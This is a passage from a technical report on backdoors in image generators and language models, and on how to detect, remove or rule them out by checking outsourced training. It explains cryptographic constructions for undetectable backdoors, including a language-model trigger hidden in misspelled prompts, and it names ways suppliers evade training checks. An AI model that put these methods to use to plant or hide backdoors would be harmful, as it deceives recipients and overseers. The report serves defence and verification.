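Wang and colleagues also tried UCE, an editing method that, like T2IShield's repair, removes the meaning of the trigger phrase. After editing, the models' FID on ordinary prompts rose to 128.5 for BadT2I's invisible character and 112.4 for EvilEdit. This makes it more plausible that T2IShield's repair ruined the models in Lin and colleagues' benchmark.

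The repair needs a reference model that behaves normally on the suspicious prompt. This model can be older and smaller than the one being repaired, since the researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to repair SDXL. But someone first has to find a prompt that contains the trigger, and these tests do not show whether the repair would remove a different trigger in the same model.

### Choosing a test

| Suspected trigger | Access available | Method | What a negative result means |
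|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the noise, fixed target image | Weights | Elijah or PureDiffusion | The search found no pattern that makes the pictures alike. It may have missed a complex trigger. |
| Pattern in the noise, any target | Weights, and thresholds from clean models | TERD | The search found no large shift of the kind that the known noise attacks use. A prompt trigger remains possible. |
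| Noise supplied by outsiders | The incoming noise and a recovered trigger | TERD's input filter | This input does not appear to contain the recovered trigger. It may contain another. |
| Text in the prompt, fixed target image | Attention maps | T2IShield | This prompt probably does not release a fixed image. It could still release a patch or a replaced object. |
| Text in the prompt, any target | Noise predictions and 500 clean prompts | Backdoor Sentinel | This prompt caused no unusual jump. For replaced objects the verdict is often wrong, and untried prompts remain unchecked. |
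| Text in the prompt, fixed target image | Finished pictures only | UFID | The pictures varied normally for this prompt. The test says little about patches or replaced objects. |
| Text in the prompt | Prompts only | Small changes to every prompt | The method gives no verdict. Normal pictures may mean that the change broke the trigger or that there was none. |

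## What inspection of a finished model cannot rule out

The tests described so far check for traces that known attacks happen to leave. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, a supplier can plant a backdoor without leaving any trace that a recipient could use to detect it. Each proof covers particular models under particular conditions, so the exact meaning of "undetectable" matters.

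### What "undetectable" means

The proofs compare an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also gives the supplier a secret key to the backdoor. Let h be an honest model, h̃ a backdoored one and T a test that outputs 1 when it finds a model suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if

$$\big|\Pr[T(h)=1]-\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for every permitted test, with ε close to zero.

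Most results cover only efficient tests, which a computer can finish in a reasonable time. A slower test might succeed, such as by trying every possible key, but it could take longer than the age of the universe. These results assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as modern encryption does. A statistical result is stronger because it covers every test, however long the test runs. For a statistical result, the smallest possible ε is the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models. If that distance is 0.1 and half of all delivered models have a backdoor, no test can be right more than 55% of the time.

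The results also differ in whether the tester has black-box or white-box access. The main ones are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024), and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

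| Construction | Models covered | Tester's access | Tests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature (2022) | Any classifier | Black-box | All efficient ones |
| Tampered random numbers (2022) | Two types of network with one hidden layer | White-box | All efficient ones |
| Obfuscation (2024) | Obfuscated classifiers and, with a further assumption, language models | White-box | All efficient ones |
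| Tampered first layer (2026) | Deep networks that meet three constraints | White-box | All, apart from a small advantage |

### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a supplier to train a loan classifier. The supplier treats each application as a message m followed by some unimportant digits s, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Next to the classifier, it builds in a check for digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to sign model files. With k for the public key,

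$$\tilde h(m,s)=\begin{cases}\text{the supplier's choice} & \text{if Verify}(k,m,s)=\text{true},\\ h(m,s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The supplier can then sell rejected applicants a service that replaces the unimportant digits with a valid signature.

Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Even someone who reads the network and sees the public key has no efficient way to find a single input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. Examples of triggered applications do not help either, because a signature for one message is useless for another. This property is called non-replicability.

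However, the construction is not designed to hide the signature check from a recipient with white-box access. It resembles the second generator with a switch, except that the switch requires a valid cryptographic signature. For some signature schemes, the check fits into a four-layer network, so adding it need not deepen a classifier that already has more than four layers.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that further training may not remove such a backdoor. They can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change the converted network, whatever the loss function. A recipient who tried to fine-tune it would presumably notice that nothing happened, and may become suspicious.

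### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box result in the 2022 paper concerns random Fourier features, a way of building a classifier with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest supplier draws the numbers g and b at random, keeps them fixed and trains only the weights w. A dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor by drawing g and b from a distribution with a hidden pattern, then training w in the same way on the same data. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from those an honest supplier would draw. Even a full record of the training data, the weights and the supposedly random draws would then not expose the backdoor.

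The supplier triggers the backdoor by adding its key to an input. This shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose two cosines equal 0.4 and −0.3 and have weights of 2 and 1. Their weighted sum is 0.5, so the classifier approves the loan. Adding the key changes the sum to about −0.5, and the classifier refuses the loan.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Both constructions are replicable, because anyone who sees an input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to get the key. They also cover only networks with a single hidden layer and a random first set of weights. Quanta Magazine (2023) described this focus on relatively simple models as a trade-off for mathematical rigour. It is still unknown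 whether such a backdoor would survive if the recipient then trained all the weights.

### Hiding the check by obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. It might help hide the signature check, but Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that obfuscation alone would make a backdoor undetectable to someone with white-box access. Kalavasis and colleagues address this by assuming that honest suppliers also obfuscate their models, for example to protect trade secrets or private training data. The recipient must then distinguish an obfuscated network with a backdoor from an obfuscated network without one.

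In their construction, the supplier converts a trained network into a circuit of logical operations, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. An honest supplier does the same without adding the backdoor. The circuit stores a scrambled password and activates the backdoor only if the input contains the right password and a valid signature.

The proof considers replacing the stored value, a scrambled password, with a random string. Almost certainly no password would match that string, so the circuit would always behave like an honest one. The obfuscation guarantees that nobody can efficiently distinguish the obfuscated versions of two circuits that always behave alike. Nobody can efficiently distinguish a scrambled password from a random string either. Together, these facts make the backdoored network indistinguishable from an honest one.

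For language models, the supplier combines an honest model with a malicious one, and a message hidden in the prompt switches between them. Kalavasis and colleagues use typing errors to illustrate how to hide the message. If a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1, a prompt that looks slightly careless can carry a message. They assume that a suitable way of hiding messages exists and do not construct one. They leave for later work the question of whether someone who has seen such prompts could write new ones.

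Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues agree that this type of obfuscation is far from practical. The result also depends on obfuscation being normal practice. The theorem doesn't apply to a recipient who accepts only unobfuscated networks, although other undetectable backdoors remain possible.

### A backdoor in the first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues need no obfuscation, and their theorem holds even if the recipient has unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks that meet three constraints:

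- The first layer is a matrix A of normally distributed random numbers, which training leaves unchanged. It has fewer outputs (m) than inputs (n).
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz. This means that a small change in what they receive can't change their output greatly, and a large change can't leave their output almost the same.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

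All three constraints have precedents in machine learning, but together they exclude many ordinary networks. A ten-class classifier, for example, usually has to compress its data again in a later layer, which breaks the second constraint.

The backdoor is a secret list z of ones and minus ones. The supplier picks z first and then draws the first layer's matrix A so that Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to any input hardly changes the output of the first layer, and so hardly changes the output of the later layers. Suppose one row of the matrix is (0.8, 1.3, 0.5) and z is (1, −1, 1). The row turns the input (10, 20, 30) into 8 + 26 + 15 = 49. Adding z gives (11, 19, 31), which the row turns into 8.8 + 24.7 + 15.5 = 49 as well. The supplier can therefore make two different inputs that produce nearly the same output, for instance to get a false match from a system that compares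 images.

The tampered matrix is not perfectly random. Some random matrices nearly cancel more lists of ones and minus ones than others do, and the supplier's method produces those matrices slightly too often. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at most

$$\varepsilon=\tilde O\big(\sqrt{m/n}\big),$$

where the notation hides constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the square root is 0.1.

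A recipient can gain almost this much by simply adding up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In the example, the sum averages one million for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a tampered one. But it varies by about 1,400 between honest matrices, so this test would be right only about 51% of the time. Under the theorem, a better test could improve on this only by constants and logarithmic factors. A statistically undetectable backdoor can therefore leave a faint trace, but the trace is very weak evidence of whether any single model has been tampered with.

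### What the key is worth

A hidden key is dangerous only if its owner can do something that others cannot. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define the strength of a backdoor as

$$\frac{\text{smallest output difference that an outsider can efficiently find}}{\text{largest output difference after adding } z}.$$

The numerator covers any pair of different inputs that an outsider can produce. A strength above 1 means that the key gives a real advantage. For their own construction they prove a strength of at least

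$$\tilde\Omega\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}\right),$$

where β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, this is about 10²⁷ before dividing by β and allowing for the hidden factors. The division can matter a great deal. A common activation function, the leaky ReLU, shrinks negative values to a hundredth at its default setting, which can cost a factor of 100 for every layer.

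By the same measure, the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features has a strength below 1, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find more effective manipulations than the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no real advantage over anyone else who wants to fool the classifier.

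Bogdanov and colleagues trained a model on Fashion-MNIST to show that their constraints allow useful networks. The model turns each clothing picture into an embedding, so that similar pictures get similar embeddings. A simple classifier using these embeddings got about 89% of test pictures right, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. With the backdoor, a picture of an ankle boot and its altered version had much more similar embeddings than two different ankle boots. The researchers added a scaled-up z to make the change larger, and had to make the pictures greyer to keep the pixel values within range. This lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

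The demonstration does not confirm the theorem at this size. The first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs, so √(m/n) is about 0.57, and the formula for strength gives about 0.02 even before dividing by β. At these values, the theorem guarantees nothing useful to an attacker. The backdoor can still work if the supplier makes Az much smaller than the theorem allows, but then a test with unlimited time might find it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that all efficient tests would still fail, but leave the question open.

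Small experiments support them. For matrices with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted z gave outputs between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ in size. Three search algorithms that were not given z found no output smaller than 0.03. A standard statistical test for normality found nothing unusual in the rows of a tampered matrix. Better algorithms may exist, so these trials are weaker evidence than the proof.

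Research on undetectable backdoors is also moving towards more ordinary models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe two papers from May 2026 on modern image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues prove, under a different assumption, that efficient tests cannot detect their backdoor. Eggen and colleagues report that their backdoor withstood several defences applied after training.

### The backdoor as proof of who trained the model

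An honest developer could use the same construction to prove that it trained a model. It would plant z during training and reveal it in a dispute. Anyone could then run the model on z and on an input of all zeros, and check that the two outputs are nearly identical. This takes two queries and no access to the weights. No outsider could efficiently find a z that passes the check, even with access to the full model.

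After the developer reveals z, anyone can claim it as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without revealing it. They expect that the proof could be efficient because the check is simple.

The proof would let a recipient link a model to its developer even if somebody had removed the signature file. It would not show whether the training data were clean. Offering the proof also shows that the developer holds a working backdoor, so the recipient would have to trust the developer not to use the key. Quantisation might destroy both the proof and the backdoor, because rounding the weights disturbs the near-perfect cancellation in Az.

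### How far the theorems reach generators

Most of these results don't carry over directly to generators, and the 2026 backdoor carries over least. In an image generator, it would make two latent inputs produce almost the same picture, but the supplier could not choose the picture or use the backdoor to make the generator produce a target distribution. A typical GAN also violates the backdoor's constraints, because it takes continuous inputs, expands them instead of compressing them, and trains its first layer.

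The language-model construction by Kalavasis and colleagues comes closest to the threat of a hidden target, as this report uses the term, but it is also the least practical of the constructions. Its trigger causes a complete malicious model to take over, and that model can write anything.

The signature idea seems the easiest to transfer to generative models. A supplier could reserve the least significant digits of the latent input for a signature and switch to a second generator when the signature is valid. The 2022 paper proves its theorem for classifiers, but the argument that nobody can forge a signature does not depend on what the model outputs. If the theorem carries over, a recipient with black-box access could know the exact target image and still have no efficient way to find an input that produces it. The gradient search that exposed most of the tampered GANs would then fail. White-box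 access would still help, because the recipient could look for the signature check.

This is consistent with the proof that a continuous generator with a backdoor must sometimes leak a target-like output in ordinary use. The proof shows only that the detection probability is above zero, while an undetectable backdoor needs a probability so small that no feasible number of samples would reveal it. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise require that triggered inputs be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. If one random input in 2¹²⁸ leaks, the probability is above zero but too small to detect by sampling. The proof also assumes continuity, and a signature check is a kind of switch, so a backdoor that uses one may not leak at all.

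There is also evidence that results about classifiers may not apply to generators, though it comes from work on manipulated inputs and not planted backdoors. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies inputs that fool every defender in a class. It shows that if the attacker has quadratically more computing power than the defender, every learnable classification task allows either such an attack or a successful defence. Below that gap, this either-or result does not hold for generative tasks. A defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model published in advance.

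### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A recipient may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

An older method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the classifier's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, the result stays the same for all inputs within a distance of

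$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. This protects against a trigger that changes the input by less than R. But a supplier who knows the noise level can use a larger change. It can also corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that the majority answer is wrong too.

The 2024 defence avoids that neighbourhood by querying the model on random inputs elsewhere. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers for 15% of sums, and the user doesn't know which. To compute 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and enters 17 + 40, then 25 − 40, and then the sum of the two results, 57 + (−15) = 42. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most frequent result, the chance of error soon becomes tiny, even if the calculator's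 maker deliberately corrupted 17 + 25.

*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains a similar trick for polynomials. The recipient draws a random line through the input of interest and queries the model at other points on that line. If the correct answers follow a polynomial of degree 2, three points are enough. Suppose the input of interest is at position 0 and the model outputs 5, 10 and 17 at positions 1, 2 and 3. Only t² + 2t + 2 fits, so if those three answers are right, the correct answer at position 0 is 2, whatever the model outputs there. In the simplest version, all three are right at least two-thirds of the time if the model errs on at most one-ninth of all inputs.

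Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to real-valued inputs whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. For certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model. They need only black-box access, and the cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

The guarantee holds only if the correct answers have a known structure of the right kind, because provably no secure method works for every distribution of data. The delivered model must also be accurate on average, which the recipient can check with clean examples. The procedure must require fewer resources than training a new model, or there would be no reason to use the delivered one.

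It is not clear that generators meet the first condition, because a latent input has no correct picture that a recipient could recover from other pictures. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. The closest practical equivalent for a GAN is repair by distillation, which worked on small digit generators but has no such guarantee. A recipient who wants stronger assurance has to check the training as well as the finished weights.

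## Checking training that someone else carries out

A recipient that commissions a generator can specify the training exactly before the work starts and demand records that show whether the supplier followed the specification. Researchers have proposed four main ways to check this. Each tests for departures from the agreed procedure, so the recipient doesn't have to guess the trigger or the target.

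| Method | Record | Who checks it | What the recipient must trust | Added cost | Tried on a generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated execution | Weights before and after selected stretches of training | The recipient, with the help of other training providers | Enough honest providers that don't collude | Every repeated step, once per extra provider | No |
| Proof-of-learning and later signed logs | Intermediate weights, or short summaries of them, and the data used | Anyone with the record and the means to check it | That forging a history is hard | Storage and some repeated steps; up to 19% more time for a recent version | Yes, language models with up to 2 billion weights |
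| Zero-knowledge proofs | Commitments to the data and weights, and a proof for each step | Anyone, usually within seconds | The cryptography and the proof software | About 1,000 times the training step itself | Yes, adapters for language models with up to 13 billion weights |
| Attested hardware | A signed statement of the code that the chip loaded | Anyone who can verify the manufacturer's signature | The chip's maker and design | About three times the training time on four processors, after tuning | Only to measure speed |

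### What to fix before training starts

Each method checks the training against a specification, so a supplier can exploit anything the specification leaves open. The recipient has to specify at least four things.

The first thing to check is the data, including the order in which the supplier uses them. A supplier can plant a backdoor just by reordering clean examples, according to earlier research cited in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025).

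The code must include the network's structure, the loss and all settings. TrAIL, for example, differs from normal GAN training only by an extra term in the loss.

A check of the training cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the initial weights. When Jia and colleagues gave honest providers a model that already had a backdoor, their method correctly found nothing wrong with the providers' work.

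The random seeds determine the initial weights of a new network, the order of the data and, for a GAN, the latent inputs during training, so neither the supplier nor the recipient should choose them alone. Each can pick a secret number and send the other its hash. Once both have the hashes, they can reveal the numbers and use the sum as the seed. Deriving the initial weights from this seed with agreed code also prevents the supplier from hiding a backdoor in them.

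Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that the trainer publish one hash of the whole specification before it starts:

$$h = H\big(H(\text{structure}) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, R(w_0)\big).$$

Here w₀ is the initial weights, ‖ joins the parts, and R is the root of a hash tree over the dataset, which lets the trainer prove later that a particular example belongs to it. The code and seeds need hashes too.

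Even with all this fixed, two runs done honestly can differ slightly, because graphics processors add numbers in varying order and rounding makes the result depend on that order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing a fixed order slowed training of a language model with seven billion weights by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight processors.

### Replicated execution

Jia and colleagues consider a client with little computing power of its own that can hire several cloud providers. Their method works as follows:

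1. The client sends the job to a main provider in stretches of k training steps and downloads the weights after each stretch.
2. For some stretches, chosen at random, it also sends the same job and the same starting weights to the other providers.
3. It measures the distance between every pair of returned models.
4. It looks for the tightest cluster among these distances. With eight honest providers out of 16, there are 120 pairs, and 28 of them consist of two honest providers.
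5. It uses a statistical test to decide whether enough of the main provider's distances belong to that cluster. If they don't, it concludes that the main provider tampered with the stretch.

The method relies on honest providers' models differing only by chance. A malicious provider has to teach its model a second task, which makes that model differ more from the honest providers' models. If each malicious provider plants a different backdoor, their models also differ from one another.

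Jia and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat a check that measures the distance between models' weights by training more slowly, which keeps the weights close to their starting values. They therefore measured distance with Zest, which compares the models' behaviour. It hides parts of some reference pictures and records how each model's classifications change. Attackers who knew the exact reference pictures still couldn't make their models appear honestly trained.

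The researchers tested 16 providers in each of 15 runs. Half of the providers were malicious, each with its own backdoor. The method was right about 239 of the 240 providers (99.6%). It caught all 120 malicious ones and wrongly flagged one honest one. In a smaller test with a text classifier, it was right about all five providers.

Inspecting the finished model gave worse results than these against the same kind of attacker. Neural Cleanse, which searches classifiers for triggers, missed about half of the backdoored models when a malicious provider trained on its backdoored data at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.

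However, all these models were classifiers. Zest needs class labels, and Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable distance measure for generative models. For a GAN, the recipient could compare the pictures that two models produce from the same latent inputs. But ReX changed ordinary pictures so little that chance differences between honest training runs would probably hide the change.

The method also needs about six honest providers for its usual statistical test, so the client has to hire eight if three-quarters of the available providers are honest. With only three providers, two of them honest, the researchers had to send the same job to each provider five times. The method also worked poorly when they increased the learning rate tenfold, because honest models then differed too much.

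### The cost and the odds

Repeating 5% of the training steps at two further providers adds 2 × 5% = 10% to the computing, assuming one repeat per provider is enough. With eight providers in total, it adds 35%. With three providers in total and five copies at each, 14 of the 15 copies are extra, which adds 70%.

Exact reproduction would avoid most of this. If every provider uses the same seeds and adds numbers in the same order, honest results match to the last bit, and the recipient doesn't need a statistical test or a distance measure. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that one honest provider is then enough if a referee can settle disputes. The referee only has to repeat the step on which the providers disagree.

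This version should also work for generative models, because comparing two files doesn't depend on what the model produces. Jia and colleagues did not test it, since their providers used different seeds. It also requires every training run to use the same type of processor and the same software.

The chance of catching a dishonest supplier depends on the share of training steps it tampered with, and is calculated in the same way as for sampling a generator's outputs. If the supplier tampered with 1% of the steps and the recipient repeats 300 steps chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them was tampered with is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In a run of 100,000 steps, those 300 are 0.3% of the training, so repeating them at two further providers adds 0.6% to the computing.

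Some attacks would tamper with many steps. If a supplier hid half a day of the retraining used against StyleGAN in the generator's original 41-day run, the tampering would take up about 1.2% of the run, and 300 checks would detect it about 97% of the time.

A sudden edit, such as EvilEdit's, is much harder to catch, because a supplier could make it between two training steps. A recipient that repeats 5% of the steps has a 5% chance of repeating the one that would reveal the edit. The chance is also 5% if the recipient repeats 5% of the training in long stretches and the supplier tampers with only one stretch.

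The recipient can improve these odds by deliberately choosing some of the steps to repeat. A large edit may show up as an unusually big change in the weights, so the recipient should repeat the steps with the biggest changes. It should also repeat the end of the run, because a backdoor planted there is not followed by further training that might weaken it.

### Proof-of-learning and its successors

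Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 to let developers prove that a model was theirs. The developer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used to get from each version to the next. A checker loads one version, repeats the training from there and compares the result with the next saved version. The results differ slightly even when the developer is honest, so the checker has to accept a close match.

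The scheme relied on the claim that forging such a history would take at least as much work as honest training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues soon refuted this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They showed that an attacker can adjust a data point until training on it appears to lead to a model of the attacker's choice. This let them build a valid proof with much less work than honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) also criticized the scheme.

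A supplier could forge a proof-of-learning by adjusting data points, making a tampered generator appear to have been trained honestly. A recipient that fixed the training data and its hashes beforehand has some protection, because an adjusted data point would no longer match its hash. Proof-of-learning alone is still not enough reason to accept a model.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) replaces the saved models with a signed log of every update. The log contains hashes of the data and short summaries of the weights before and after each update. The system replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that they match the declared procedure.

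Each summary is a weighted sum of the model's weights. Changing only one of the weights in a sum changes the sum, so a supplier has to change at least two to keep it the same. With two suitably chosen sums, the supplier has to change at least three. The real system uses many sums, so any change that leaves them all the same has to affect many weights, which makes it hard to hide from the replay.

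Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to two billion weights. It made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. It almost always detected swapped, added and omitted training data when the changes were as extensive as known poisoning attacks require. In the test closest to a backdoor, the researchers tried to change a finished model's answers to a few chosen texts without changing the summaries. The check detected every attempt they report.

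Spreading the altered data evenly over the training favours the defence. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If a supplier swapped one into each of 250 steps, replaying a random 1% of the steps would catch it about 92% of the time. If it put ten into each of 25 steps, the chance would fall to about 22%, although concentrated poison might not work as well.

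The system's main weakness is that the replay runs on the supplier's own machines, where a small, obfuscated program signs the log. Liu and Sharma assume that the supplier can't imitate or alter the program, but a supplier with full control of the machine has the time and motive to try. The recipient also needs the complete initial state of the training.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a supplier carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The supplier first publishes commitments, short fingerprints of the data and weights that prevent it from changing them later. Software then turns a training step into equations between whole numbers, and the supplier proves that its secret values satisfy them.

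Much of the work in training consists of long sums, such as those in matrix multiplication. In each round of a protocol called sumcheck, the checker sends a random number and the supplier answers, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a million terms therefore takes 20 rounds, and a supplier that made a false claim would almost certainly fail one of them. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, the supplier proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

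A proof takes much more computation to produce than to check. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that early practical systems handled little more than logistic regression, a very simple kind of classifier. A later system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of the image classifier VGG-11.

By 2026, the largest models used in proofs of training had 13 billion weights, but only a small part of each was being trained. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only an adapter. According to Xia and colleagues, who call the system by its later name, VeriLoRA, each step took 122 to 249 seconds to prove for language models with three to 13 billion weights. Proving a step took about 1,000 times as long as running it.

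At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take about 69 hours on one data-centre processor, while the training would take around four minutes. Proving 300 randomly chosen steps would take about 21 hours. Random sampling only works if the supplier has committed to every step before it learns which ones it must prove.

Other systems connect the training steps to the finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a released model was made by training a public starting model on a committed dataset with a declared training program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which an auditor can later ask for the result of a calculation on the committed data and weights. A recipient could use this to count certain kinds of training examples without seeing the data.

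Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also point out that existing proofs use a whole-number version of the training, which differs slightly from what the graphics processor computes. They propose a design that would prove the processor's own arithmetic and add only a few per cent to the cost of training. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months, so contracts cannot rely on it yet.

A recipient should also check what a proof covers. Liang and colleagues call their system a proof of training, but it proves only how well a fixed model scores on data an auditor chooses. A generator with a backdoor could still get an excellent score. Proving the main operations for a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds.

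Secrecy also has limited value to most recipients, because they will get the finished weights anyway. It matters if the supplier wants to keep its data or methods private. Otherwise, repeating training steps elsewhere takes far less computation.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an area that even the machine's operator cannot read or change. The chip can also sign a statement that identifies the program it loaded, a process called attestation. Recent NVIDIA data-centre graphics processors, such as the H100 and B200, support this kind of protected computing.

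The technology is mainly sold to customers who don't trust the company that runs the computers. If the recipient doesn't trust the supplier either, and the supplier wrote the training program, the signed statement shows only that this program ran. The recipient must also read the program, approve its hash in advance and check that the statement covers the data and the resulting weights.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured how much trusted execution environments (TEEs) slow down training. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average as it did without the protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model. The GPUs exchange results after each step, and the hardware encrypts everything that leaves a GPU. In the usual arrangement, four GPUs need six rounds of exchange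 and eight need 14. Sending fewer, larger packets reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times.

The test on GPT-2-XL, a generative model, measured speed, not whether the hardware could expose a dishonest supplier. The guarantee also doesn't cover secrets that leak through side channels such as timing or power use. Xia and colleagues add that the recipient must trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area.

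### Why poisoned data pass every check

All four methods can show that the supplier followed the specification, but not that the specification was safe. Suppose the agreed dataset contains 250 documents that an outsider planted on the web. Honest providers will all train the same backdoor into their models, and their results will match. A zero-knowledge proof will be valid, and the protected chip will sign a true statement.

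The same applies to a malicious line in the agreed code or a backdoor in a downloaded base model. A recipient that collects the data itself can trace where each part came from and leave out doubtful sources. If the supplier provides the data, the recipient needs access to it, and even careful inspection may miss a few hundred bad examples among millions.

### Terms for a training contract

If a recipient is allowed to share its data with a second provider, having that provider exactly repeat selected training steps currently looks like the most practical check. This needs no special cryptography and works for any kind of generator, although nobody appears to have tested it on a generator with a backdoor. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to several companies could repeat the steps on its own computers or require the original provider to train on attested hardware.

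The recipient should put the following terms in the contract before the supplier starts:

- Both sides agree on the data, their order, the code, the initial weights, the method of drawing seeds, the software versions and the type of processor. They keep signed hashes of all these.
- The supplier sends the recipient a hash of the weights and the optimiser's internal state after every step. The optimiser is the part of the training software that calculates each update.
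- The recipient chooses which steps to repeat only after it has received these hashes. Otherwise, the supplier could behave honestly on those steps alone.
- The supplier keeps enough saved states to restart from any step. For a generator with one billion weights, the weights alone take up two gigabytes per saved state at 16 bits each. The supplier can save space by storing every hundredth state and recomputing those in between.
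- The recipient may send the data, code and saved states to another provider or an auditor of its choice.
- The hash of the delivered weights matches the last entry in the record, which rules out changes after the training.
- The supplier discloses any hidden behaviour it adds on purpose, including ownership marks.
- The contract states what happens after a mismatch. The supplier first gets a chance to explain it, since a software update can cause one. If it can't, the recipient may reject the model without having to prove that it contains a backdoor.
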